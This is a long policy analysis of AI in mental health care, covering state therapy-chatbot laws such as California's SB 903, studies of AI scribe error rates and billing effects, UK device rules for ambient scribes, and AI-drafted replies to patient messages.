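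The argument also has a moral version. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) argues that conscience makes people take time over decisions with moral weight, and that giving such decisions to a machine lets them avoid guilt and regret. A more accurate system wouldn't remove this worry and might make it worse, since people tend to pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right.

Accountability therefore passes the test, but it supports a rule about who is responsible for the AI's work, not necessarily a ban on AI contact. As it stood in July 2026, SB 903 made professionals responsible for lawfully using the AI tools they chose, and employers responsible for the tools they required or authorised. The California Hospital Association and California Medical Association objected that licensing law already prohibits psychotherapy delivered by AI, and that the bill would restrict tools that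 direct patients to the right care.

Without a therapy chatbot law, Pennsylvania used its medical licensing law to sue Character.AI in May 2026, according to Lopopolo (2026) in *U.S. states are all over the map*. A state investigator had found a chatbot that presented itself as a psychiatrist and gave an invalid licence number. Utah, by contrast, protects companies that file a thorough safety policy from claims that their chatbots practised therapy without a licence.

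Patients need someone to answer for the harm AI does even when it has no direct contact with them, as when an insurer's software causes them to lose coverage. And when AI does have direct contact, an accountable professional may already be present. For example, a therapist might use AI for a role-play during a session, which Colorado allows and Illinois apparently does not. A clinic can provide accountability by naming a person responsible for every AI task that could do serious harm, whether or not it involves direct contact, and giving that person the time and authority to stop it.

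### Objections on principle

Some people think it is wrong for a machine to do certain jobs, however well it does them. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard tried to measure how common this view is. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes their survey of 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Participants gave two ratings to each occupation they were shown, first for AI as it was at the time and then for an imagined AI that outperformed people at lower cost.

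Support for automation rose from 30 percent of occupations to 58 percent, so concerns about performance explained much of the resistance. People continued to object to automating a smaller group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article on the same survey, reports that automating about 12 percent of occupations met strong moral repugnance.

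This is direct evidence that objections to AI therapists are not only about errors. But the result for any single job is rough, because the paper has about 25 ratings per occupation (23,570 in total), according to the abstract reproduced in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). The questions were also hypothetical, and Riley expects that people may feel differently when automation happens.

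The survey also asked about whole occupations, and someone who objects to replacing therapists may not mind an AI system leading a breathing exercise that a therapist has chosen. About 94 percent of respondents favoured using current AI to assist human workers.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked workers about AI in their own jobs, and 28 percent expressed fears or negative feelings. The most common concern in that group, at 45 percent, was that AI wasn't accurate or reliable enough, while only 16 percent mentioned its lack of human qualities. Objections on principle may be less common for the tasks people know best, though the survey covered many kinds of work and did not focus on therapy.

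Not everyone objects to AI in this role. Of the people who enrolled in Hlynsson and colleagues' trial, 49 percent preferred feedback from a human, 37 percent had no particular preference and 13 percent preferred AI. People who strongly dislike AI probably didn't volunteer. Still, a ban would impose the first group's preference on everyone else, while a clinic can respect all three by offering a human to anyone who wants one. Justifying a ban by people's objections also requires believing that the public may stop a willing adult from using AI in this way because the practice itself is wrong. Some voters believe that, and a legislature can act on it, but a clinic has less reason to decide that question for its patients.

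### Protecting jobs

Illinois officials said one aim of the state's Act was to protect therapists' jobs. The National Union of Healthcare Workers co-sponsored California's SB 903, and the California Federation of Labor Unions supported it.

This argument gets stronger as AI improves, because a better system is more likely to replace people. But it doesn't explain why the law should draw the line at direct contact. Receptionists and billing clerks could also lose their jobs, and the therapy laws expressly let AI do their work.

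The argument for reserving some contact for people is more persuasive when it puts patients first. If AI takes the routine cases, clinics may train and hire fewer therapists, and patients who need a person may find it harder to get one. Moore and colleagues raise a similar concern about who will have access to human care. Although this argument is about consequences, a clinic that grades one task at a time would miss the harm, because it would come from many clinics making the same choice. A state is better placed to deal with it and could require insurers or large providers to keep enough therapists available.

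### What people do when the answer is no

One argument against reserving some contact for people is that too few people are available to provide it. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the research on Therabot, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Moore and colleagues, who oppose AI therapists, cite an estimate that only 48 percent of Americans who need mental health care receive it.

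Many people already use general chatbots instead. In one survey that Moore and colleagues cite, nearly half of US adults who used language models and had a diagnosed mental health condition had turned to them for support. More than half of those found it helpful, while 9 percent received incorrect, dismissive or offensive responses. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a 2026 survey of users, found that about 80 percent considered such conversations helpful and 11 percent had negative experiences. People who have been harmed or disappointed by a chatbot are less likely to still be using one, so these figures probably make chatbots look better than they are.

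Many of the therapy laws don't cover general chatbots not marketed as therapy. A ban could therefore remove a supervised tool and leave its users with an unsupervised one. The company behind the therapy app Ash makes this complaint in Illinois, where it blocked access to the app and urged people to email their legislators. Another app, Earkick, stayed available, and its company changed its description from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care".

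How much this matters depends on how many people switch. Suppose a clinic's supervised chatbot would do 2 units of harm a month, and a general chatbot would do 10 if all the same patients used it instead. Ignoring the benefits of both, a ban prevents 2 units of harm and causes 10 units times the share of patients who switch, so it increases total harm once that share passes 20 percent. If the general chatbot were only twice as harmful, the threshold would be 50 percent.

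None of the trials and surveys described here measures that share. The Associated Press story reports that apps blocked Illinois users, but not what those users did next. A researcher could compare the use of general chatbots for emotional support in Illinois and in a similar state without a ban, before and after August 2025. Without good figures of this kind, the concern that the bans cause this shift is plausible but unproven.

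It is also uncertain how much safer a dedicated therapy app is than a general chatbot. In Moore and colleagues' tests, the therapy chatbots did worse than GPT-4o, and Kuta and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit between their app and ChatGPT. Ye, Chen and colleagues (*GenAI-DBT*, 2026) found that the tone of users' messages improved more with a therapy-based chatbot than with a general one, but their pilot had only 45 students in three groups.

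Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, has some evidence of its own. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 adults who used the company's model, and their average symptoms fell within ten weeks. But 57 percent were in a group that didn't respond, and the study had no control group. The access argument is therefore stronger for tools that clinicians supervise than for apps that are merely marketed as therapeutic.

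Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills, rejects the access argument when it is applied to people with serious problems. Hillman told the Associated Press that offering them a bot because of a workforce shortage is "such a privileged position". The worry is that people with money will keep their therapists while everyone else gets software. This is a fair objection to a clinic that replaces therapists to save money, but it is much less convincing when the clinic has no therapist to offer anyone, such as at eleven at night.

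### A narrower line

The arguments that don't depend on error rates support reserving a role for a person, which is narrower than reserving all direct contact. The clinic's policy could guarantee every patient a human therapist who knows the case and is responsible for any AI used in it. It could also forbid the clinic to replace that therapist with AI unless the patient freely chooses it. This would be a category rule, so lower error rates alone would not justify dropping it.

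The breathing exercise could then go ahead where the law allows it, if the therapist has chosen it and the patient can decline. The clinic would still keep AI from answering questions about side effects or self-harm on its own, but because of the danger. It should review the evidence when the systems or their supervision change.

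## When records come to decide care

Guaranteeing every patient a human therapist protects patients less if the therapist and the prescriber rely on AI-written records. The therapy laws allow AI to write such records as support work. But a note can affect treatment long after the session, so a task that a clinic permitted as record-keeping may end up functioning as a diagnosis. This is an example of leakage, where a task permitted under one category takes on the function of a more restricted one. Ambient scribes are the best-studied case.

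### One note, from recording to treatment

Suppose a scribe is recording when a patient at the imagined clinic tells the therapist, "My mother was bipolar, and some weeks I wonder if I am too. I skipped my tablets last week because they made me feel sick."

The scribe first turns the speech into a transcript. This step calls for accuracy, and anyone with the recording can check it. In the cardiology clinic that *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes, the scribe mistranscribed the stomach medicine pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care.

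A language model then turns the transcript into a draft note. *For the record*, a 2026 review of these tools, points out that this step "requires judgment" because it involves choosing what is clinically relevant and what the record can safely omit. The draft might read, "Family history of bipolar disorder. Possible bipolar disorder. Nausea." All of it comes from something the patient said, but the draft makes a passing worry look like a clinician's suspicion and omits the skipped tablets. In a more extreme case at the cardiology clinic, a patient described a history of cancer and the draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", although advising on chemotherapy is not a cardiologist's role.

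Next, the therapist reads, corrects and signs the draft. Other readers will then assume it contains the therapist's own views.

Finally, other people and systems use the note. A billing tool scans it for diagnoses, a referral letter repeats its contents, and the AI summary for the prescriber lists bipolar disorder. The prescriber, who wasn't in the session, may change the medication because of an illness nobody has diagnosed. Or the prescriber may raise the dose because the tablets don't seem to be working, without knowing that the patient stopped taking them.

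Record-keeping becomes a matter of judgement when the model drafts the note, but the harm comes later, when someone acts on the note. The therapist's review is the main safeguard before that happens.

### How often the drafts are wrong

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of the rated drafts left out something the physician would have included, 11.5 percent contained invented information, and 9.3 percent misused something from the visit, for example by attributing it to the wrong person. These groups overlap because a draft can contain several errors. The physicians also graded each error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

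| Severity | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | Mentioned that the patient could use a computer |
| 2 | 34 | Recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's |
| 3 | 36 | Wrongly stated that the patient was on methadone |
| 4 | 16 | Wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes |
| 5 | 7 | Left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed |

The 23 errors in the top two grades were in 19 drafts, or 5.3 percent of the sample. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a potentially serious error. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and rated drafts of their own visits from memory, so they may not have noticed when a draft left out something they had forgotten. The product dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

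Other studies report much lower percentages because they count errors per sentence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. They found invented content at a rate of 1.47 percent and omissions at 3.45 percent, and judged 44 percent of the inventions significant enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If errors were spread at random, a 20-sentence note would have a 26 percent chance of containing at least one invention and a 12 percent chance of containing a significant one. Errors probably cluster in difficult visits, which would lower both figures. Even so, a clinic quoted an error rate of 1 percent should ask the vendor whether that is per sentence or per note.

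People leave things out of notes too. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, according to RT Magazine's *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the AI notes were consistently worse, especially in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. But *For the record* cites other studies in which AI notes scored well on organisation and thoroughness, so it is still unclear whether AI notes are generally worse. The Veterans study also tested the AI working alone, whereas a clinic would normally have a clinician correct the draft.

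A scribe can also copy an interpreter's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated visits containing 20 interpreting errors. One product carried 11 of the errors into the note and the other carried 12. The first repeated 8 of the 10 mistranslations of the patient, and the second repeated all 10. They repeated only 3 and 2 of the 10 mistranslations of the clinician, probably because the recording also contained the clinician's original words in English. Clinicians who don't speak the patient's language are unlikely to notice that the patient was mistranslated, even if they read the whole note.

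### The randomised trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual. Nabla reduced the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5 percent compared with usual care, while DAX made no significant difference. Scores for burnout and workload improved somewhat with both. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most commonly omissions and wrong pronouns.

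The second trial ran for 24 weeks with 66 practitioners at UW Health in Wisconsin. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, in random order. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that work exhaustion fell and that documentation took about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day, with no loss of note quality. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* puts the saving at 30 minutes. The company that makes the scribe did not fund the trial, according to Afshar and Baumann's slides, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

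A much larger study without random assignment found a similar time saving. Among 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, those who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*.

These studies were mainly about clinicians' time and wellbeing, so they are weak evidence that the notes are safe. Physicians in the UCLA trial used a scribe in about 15,000 visits and reported one mild adverse event. That is reassuring about immediate harm, but an omission may not matter until another doctor relies on the note a year later. Time spent on notes is also an ambiguous measure, because it falls both when a scribe saves the physician some typing and when the physician stops reading drafts carefully.

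### How an error stays in the record

Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States about AI agents in healthcare. One, who runs a healthcare AI start-up, warned against letting AI write a patient's history straight into the permanent record "without any human oversight". With enough patients, this participant expected "terrible mistakes" that would severely affect people's lives. Another said start-ups concentrate on billing and insurance approvals because those tasks generally don't involve patient safety.

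Both could be right, because an office task may be harmless until somebody uses the result to decide on treatment. The interviews are opinions, so they can't show how often this happens. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also cite a study of AI agents that rarely invented information when working alone. When the researchers linked the agents so that each used another's output, the rate of invention approached 14 percent.

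The earlier formula for expected harm shows why reuse matters. In the invented example, the prescriber missed 70 percent of the errors in summaries. Suppose everyone who reads a note misses errors at the same rate. If one person reads a note that contains an error, an average of 0.7 people are misled. If three people read it one after another, the average is 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34, or about 1.5, if the first to notice the error corrects it for everyone, and 2.1 if they correct only their own copies. Later readers may also be less likely than the first to notice, because a diagnosis that appears in a session note, a referral letter and a summary seems to have three sources, even though all three came from one draft.

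Aránguiz Dias and colleagues suggest that evaluations give more weight to errors that persist in the record. A clinic can do this by grading each note by its most serious later use. The session note in the earlier grid would then move from moderate to grave if the prescriber's summary draws on it.

Incident reports are unlikely to reveal much of this harm. An article on Patient Safety Learning says the UK's medical device regulator received only five reports about scribes in the year to the beginning of May, which experts blamed on providers not knowing about the reporting system or being too busy to use it. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is investigating scribes in hospitals and expects to report in summer 2027. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says this is partly because adoption of the technology is accelerating before anyone fully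 understands the safety implications.

### Billing after adoption

US insurers pay more for complex visits, and the note has to justify the billing code. A scribe that records more of a visit can therefore support a higher code, even if the patient gets the same care.

A study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) covered 1.2 million outpatient visits and 1,565 physicians. Physicians who used scribes billed 1.81 more relative value units a week (the units Medicare uses to price physicians' work), according to Digital Health Insights. That was worth about $3,044 a year per physician. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week, and insurers did not deny their claims more often. The lead author told UCSF that it is still unclear how much of the gain comes from extra services and how much from changes in coding.

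UCSF describes the 0.80 extra visits as a 2.8 percent increase, which implies about 29 visits a week. The scribe users billed 0.04 more units per visit, which by a rough estimate adds up to 1.2 units a week, or two-thirds of the total gain. Some of that may not be a change in coding, because a physician who spends less time typing may do more in each visit.

Larger shifts are harder to attribute to scribes. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that visits at six health systems moved towards higher-paying codes between 2018 and 2024. But the period began long before today's scribes went on sale, and the US billing rules for office visits changed in 2021. Trilliant thinks fuller documentation is the likely cause. Its research chief told TechTarget that physicians had probably been billing for less work than they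 did.

Insurers and hospitals, which both have money at stake, disagree about what AI coding costs. A Blue Cross Blue Shield study estimated that AI-assisted coding had added $942 million to costs through 2025, according to *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026). That figure covers hospital coding tools, not scribes alone. The American Hospital Association (AHA) rejects such claims, and its *Fact Sheet* (2026) points to other causes, such as an ageing population. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report that also concluded that scribes and billing tools raise costs. One health system in that report gained $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the gain at UCSF.

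Higher codes may still be correct. In the Wisconsin trial, billing diagnoses were more accurate with the scribe. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) considers these tools' accuracy hard to verify and their overall effect on spending uncertain.

The risk to patients comes from diagnoses that enter the record because they are billable. According to the industry site HLTH (2026), some products scan the whole chart for conditions that a physician mentioned but never formally listed. "Possible bipolar disorder" in the imagined patient's note is one such mention. If a tool adds it to the patient's list of conditions and the biller accepts it, an administrative task will have produced a diagnosis that appears in the next summary.

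### Where the UK draws the line

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. NHS England published its first guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. Under that guidance, products that only transcribed were probably not devices, but those that used generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify", according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025).

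In July 2026 the MHRA set the boundary later in the process. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples:

| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a visit | No |
| Summarises a visit | No |
| Sorts information from the visit into lists, such as current medicines | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary from the visit and the record | No |
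| Summarises, and offers "insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarises, but its maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Files transcripts without review and orders tests by itself | Yes |
| Drafts a report and suggests diagnoses for a clinician to review | Yes |

With one exception, a scribe becomes a device when it adds a clinical conclusion that isn't in the conversation or the existing record. All five products in the "no" rows leave the output for a clinician to review. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't exempt a product if its features or advertising suggest otherwise.

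The exception is the scribe that only summarises but whose maker claims it guides diagnosis. It differs from an ordinary summariser only in its marketing. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar products could therefore face different rules. It also calls scribes "inference machines" because they select what is important enough to include in a summary.

The RCP is right that summarising involves judgement, and the omissions at UC Davis show that it can go wrong. But the old rule didn't provide much independent checking. The RCP notes that suppliers needed Class I registration to join the NHS list of scribe suppliers, and the MHRA requires outside certification only from Class IIa upwards. Losing the rule probably matters more for monitoring. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, says device makers must monitor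 their products after sale and report serious incidents. Makers of ordinary summarisers no longer have these duties under device law. The NHS organisations that use them are expected to do their own monitoring, and clinicians must still approve every output before anyone acts on it.

NHS England warns that a scribe that accepts free-text instructions from users may produce output beyond its intended purpose, such as a suggested diagnosis. Under the MHRA's guidance, such misuse doesn't by itself make the product a medical device, although makers should design against it. A clinician who types "list possible diagnoses" may therefore get advice from a product that nobody has assessed for that use. A clinic can avoid this by turning off free-text instructions or limiting them to layout.

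### Updates that add diagnoses, prompts or mood analysis

A scribe can also change after a clinic has approved it. The MHRA tells makers to reassess a product's status whenever they change it. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, tells NHS boards to review new functions and negotiate contracts that let them manage changes, including model updates. The two bodies expect scribes to move on to ordering medicines and tests. A small clinic has less bargaining power and may discover a new feature only after it has been turned on.

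Illinois permits AI to keep therapy notes but forbids it to detect mental states, so an update could make a lawful AI scribe unlawful. An update that adds prompts for the therapist, such as a suggestion to try a sleep diary, is probably lawful if the therapist reviews each suggestion before using it. But mood analysis that rates how sad or anxious the patient sounds is forbidden, even if the therapist checks every rating.

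An AI scribe can write down a diagnosis that the therapist states during the session, such as "this looks like depression." But if the scribe infers depression from the patient's account of poor sleep and low energy, it has arguably detected a mental state.

The hardest case may arise without an update. Mental health notes often have a section on the patient's mental status, with entries such as "mood low, affect flat". "The patient reports feeling hopeless" records what the patient said, but "affect flat" is an observation. If the scribe makes that observation, a permitted therapy note contains a forbidden inference, so an Illinois therapist should dictate or type that section. The MHRA makes a similar distinction when it lets an ordinary scribe suggest codes only for conditions that someone named. In both places, the clinic can check whether a person stated the finding or the software inferred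 it.

Colorado has no such ban, but a scribe there that starts to analyse mood would probably need new consent from the patient, because its purpose has changed.

### Signs of leakage

New output fields are the easiest sign to spot. The clinic can save a copy of the note template and compare it with the current one after each update. A new heading such as "suggested follow-up" or "risk level" means the scribe has taken on a new task, which the clinic should categorise and grade before anyone uses it. Changes within existing fields are harder to see. To find them, staff can record a few mock sessions and run them through the scribe again after each update.

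The clinic should also keep a list of every system that reads the notes, because a note becomes riskier when a new system starts using it, even if the scribe hasn't changed. NHS England suggests asking whether the user controls what the scribe writes into other systems. It also helps if each diagnosis in a summary links to the original note and names the person who made it. The prescriber could then see that "bipolar disorder" began as a patient's worry.

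The last sign is that clinicians sign notes without reading them. At UC Davis, physicians left 14.9 percent of 960 drafts unedited, and individual physicians changed between 1.9 and 69.3 percent of the words on average. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that clinicians in an Australian hospital trial accepted 58 percent of scribe outputs without modification. Unedited notes don't prove carelessness, since the UC Davis physicians reported no concerns about 68 percent of the drafts they rated. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the unedited share over time, because changes in it can be a sign that physicians are becoming less vigilant.

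Signing times are better evidence of whether a therapist read the note. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 400-word note takes about 100 seconds to read, so a therapist who opens and signs it within ten seconds can't have read it all. A long delay proves little, because the therapist may have left the note open while doing something else. If one therapist signs most notes within seconds and changes almost nothing, the clinic no longer has human review of those notes and should grade the scribe as a system that writes to the record by itself.

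## When messages about logistics become advice

A conversation about an appointment can become clinical in a single message, whereas a therapy note becomes clinical evidence slowly, as one reader after another relies on it. In the clinic's third task, the AI system answers an inbox where a scheduling request ("Can we move Tuesday?") arrives together with a symptom report ("I've been feeling a lot worse").

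The patient can also change the subject partway through, even if the clinic's rule limits what the AI writes. Suppose the AI asks whether mornings or afternoons are better, and the patient replies, "Mornings. I'm not sleeping anyway since the new tablets. Should I stop them?" The AI has done only what the clinic permitted, but the next reply needs a prescriber.

The FDA also raised this problem in 2026, when it asked for public comment on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper notes that a conversational device may start by informing users and end up telling them what to do, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026).

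### Urgent problems in routine messages

Patients sometimes use messaging for urgent medical problems. *Examining the Complexity of Patient-Outpatient Care Team Secure Message Communication* analysed 70 message threads between patients and their care teams and found an urgent medical matter in three, although the US Department of Veterans Affairs tells its patients not to use messaging for those. That is about 4 percent, but with so few threads the true share could be from 1 to 12 percent. The threads covered all kinds of subjects, so the share among scheduling requests could be different.

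Even a small share of urgent messages matters, because many organisations' messaging rules assume there will be none. A reply within one to three days is fine for a question about parking but could be far too slow for a patient who is getting worse.

Better instructions for patients would probably help only a little. In *Patient portal messaging for care coordination*, an interview study of people with chronic conditions, patients often said they knew that messaging was not for emergencies, but they differed on what counted as one. One health care provider concluded that "it's up to the patient to decide what non-urgent means". One patient used messages for things that were important but not life-threatening, and someone could easily describe their worsening depression that way.

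### Refusing, answering or passing it on

The AI could stay within its category by replying that it handles only appointments and that the patient should phone the clinic about anything else. But the patient has already told the clinic once and may not try again, especially if asking for help was hard.

A warning before the patient writes has a similar weakness. Providers interviewed for *The Rules of Engagement* suggested requiring patients to say whether they have an emergency before they can send a message. This step is easy to add and will redirect some people, but a patient who feels "a lot worse" and doesn't think of it as an emergency will click past it.

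If the AI answers the question about the tablets, it gives medical advice that nobody at the clinic has approved. If it answers only the scheduling request, writing "You're all set for Thursday the 14th!", the patient may still conclude that someone has read the message and thinks nine days is a reasonable wait.

Passing the message to a person works only if that person reads it in time. *Patient Perspectives on Portal-Based Anxiety and Depression Screening in HIV Care* found that patients doubted whether their care team would see or act on screening results promptly. One said replies through the portal usually took two or three days. Patients thought an automatic note saying the results had gone to a suitable clinician might be reassuring. But if nobody opens the message, that reassurance does harm, because the patient stops trying to reach the clinic in other ways.

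Hand-over can be quick if someone has the job of receiving messages. *Implementing UK Oncology Nursing Society–Informed Digital Symptom Triage* evaluated an NHS service in which cancer patients reported their symptoms online. Staff reviewed all 69 red alerts that arrived during working hours, 66 of them on the same day. The median time to first response was 47 minutes, and the longest was six hours.

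Those hours were nine to five on weekdays, less than a quarter of the week. Even reading a message promptly may not reveal problems that develop after it is sent. Two patients reported no serious symptoms in the morning and went to hospital later that day with new problems.

### What happens when a person edits the draft

Many clinics prefer to have AI draft the reply and a person check and send it. Drafting replies was one of the first uses of language models in electronic health records, and by 2023 the records company Epic was using OpenAI's models for it.

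In a 2023 experiment in Boston, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024, *The effect of using a large language model*) tested how GPT-4's drafts change what doctors write. GPT-4 generated 100 fictional cases of cancer patients with a question about a symptom, and an oncologist checked them for realism. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send. Each doctor handled 26 cases at each stage, which gave 156 assessments of the drafts.

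The doctors judged that a draft, if sent unedited, posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1 percent) and of death in one (0.6 percent). Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was, and few of the errors were about medical facts. A scheduling assistant could make the same mistake, because the urgency of the patient's message determines whether an appointment on Thursday the 14th is soon enough.

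The editing changed the drafts little on average. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. When Chen and colleagues sorted the contents of every reply into ten categories, the edited replies differed clearly from those doctors wrote unaided, but not detectably from the drafts.

Doctors writing their own replies were also more likely to tell the patient to come in or to say what they would do next, while the AI drafts were more likely to explain the symptom, suggest ways to manage it at home and describe what to do if it got worse. A clinic that lets AI draft replies about appointments could therefore send out much more medical advice, under human signatures, than its staff would have written.

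For this reason, human review alone doesn't keep a draft in its category. A reviewer checks whether the draft is acceptable, and a paragraph of sensible advice about sleep usually is, so nobody asks whether the clinic meant to give that advice in a reply about Tuesday's appointment. A missing "please come in today" is also harder to notice than a wrong sentence, as are omissions in AI scribes' notes.

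The doctors also said the drafts improved efficiency in 77 percent of cases. With them, agreement between doctors on the content of a reply rose from a kappa of 0.10, barely better than chance, to 0.52. More consistent replies are good for patients if the draft is right, but if it is wrong, several doctors may make the same mistake, and a colleague giving a second opinion is less likely to catch it after seeing the same draft.

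This experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of model quality. It used GPT-4 and invented patients, and its harm ratings don't show how many dangerous errors remained after editing. The finding about editing may stay relevant longer, because it is more about the doctors than the model.

Later studies mostly rate the drafts highly. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* found that reviewers often judged them to be as informative as clinicians' replies and more empathetic. But *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covered 35 studies of AI drafts, found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts. They edited nearly all the ones they did use, and the measured time savings were inconsistent.

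Replies from newer models need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 real messages without knowing which system had written them.

| Source of draft | Quality (out of 5) | Editing effort (1 to 4, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's built-in tool | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| GPT-4.1, set up by the hospital | 4.27 | 1.46 |
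| Gemini 2.5 Pro, set up by the hospital | 4.39 | 1.41 |

Cao and colleagues state that their results don't establish clinical safety. An average quality score is weak evidence of performance on the rare messages in which urgency matters most, and 51 messages may include only one or two of those.

One possible remedy is for the clinician to read the patient's message and pick an action from a short list, such as "call today", "see this week" or "keep the appointment", before seeing any draft. The AI then writes a reply based on that decision. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but it would at least ensure that the clinician judges urgency without being influenced by a draft.

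### California's attempt to restrict triage

California's legislature tried to write the boundary between scheduling and clinical judgement into law. SB 903, which Senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2026, took its title and most of its categories from the Illinois Act. Amendments added a restriction on "triage or screening" that Illinois doesn't have. The final text defines this as assessing a person's health concerns and symptoms to determine the urgency, clinical nature or appropriate level of their need for psychotherapy.

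The legislators took several attempts to decide how strict to be. In June the bill banned AI from making such assessments at all, while another clause set out how to get a patient's consent for AI to record them. In July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Padilla agreed to allow the restricted uses with "review and approval by a licensed professional". Those uses were the four that Illinois bans, plus triage or screening. AI could also have held therapeutic conversations with patients without such approval if the FDA had cleared it for that purpose and it complied with federal privacy law.

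The last amendments, in August, listed three things that AI could do without any approval:

1. It could recommend that someone who expresses serious mental health concerns talk to a licensed professional about therapy.
2. It could give a patient a standard questionnaire, add up the score and send both the answers and the score to a professional. It could not use them to judge the patient's condition or how urgently the patient needed care.
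3. It could schedule, confirm and cancel appointments and send reminders, as long as this involved no therapeutic communication and no triage or screening.

The second exemption would have worked fairly well for the clinic's depression questionnaire. The AI would have had to send the answers along with the total, so a prescriber would have seen the ticked box about suicidal thoughts even when the total was low. But the AI could not have moved that questionnaire ahead of the others by itself.

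The third exemption works badly for the patient who wants to move Tuesday's appointment. If the AI reads "a lot worse" and offers this patient tomorrow's cancelled slot ahead of everyone else, it has assessed a health concern to determine urgency, so a professional would have had to approve the offer. If the AI ignores the sentence and books the slot nine days later, it has only scheduled an appointment, and no approval would have been needed. Ignoring the sentence is more dangerous but would have been easier to defend, although professionals also had a general duty to use AI in a clinically appropriate way. A clinic could have avoided the problem by sending every such message to a clinician.

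### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers sponsored the bill with the healthcare workers' union. Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* describes AI as a tool for professionals that "cannot be the professional itself". It also says that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, and that companies have begun selling "AI therapists" to meet the demand.

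The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses family therapists, social workers and counsellors, wanted changes to the bill before fully supporting it. Its *Bill Analysis* (2026) reports a few recent complaints about AI, including one about a therapist who used it during a session to guide what to say to a client. The board expected the bill to add about 150 complaints a year. It also asked which board would investigate a chatbot that didn't claim to belong to any particular profession. The final text left that decision to the director of the state's consumer affairs department.

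The bill's opponents included the technology industry group TechNet, the state chamber of commerce, the telehealth company Teladoc and the state's hospital and medical associations. Teladoc argued that the bill's definition of triage covered onboarding systems that clinics had used for years. It also argued that the bill conflicted with a California law that requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts. That criticism was strongest while the bill banned emotion detection outright, and the July amendment partly addressed it.

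TechNet said in August that the bill would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools at a time when behavioural health workers were scarce. Both sides therefore cited the shortage of therapists in their arguments.

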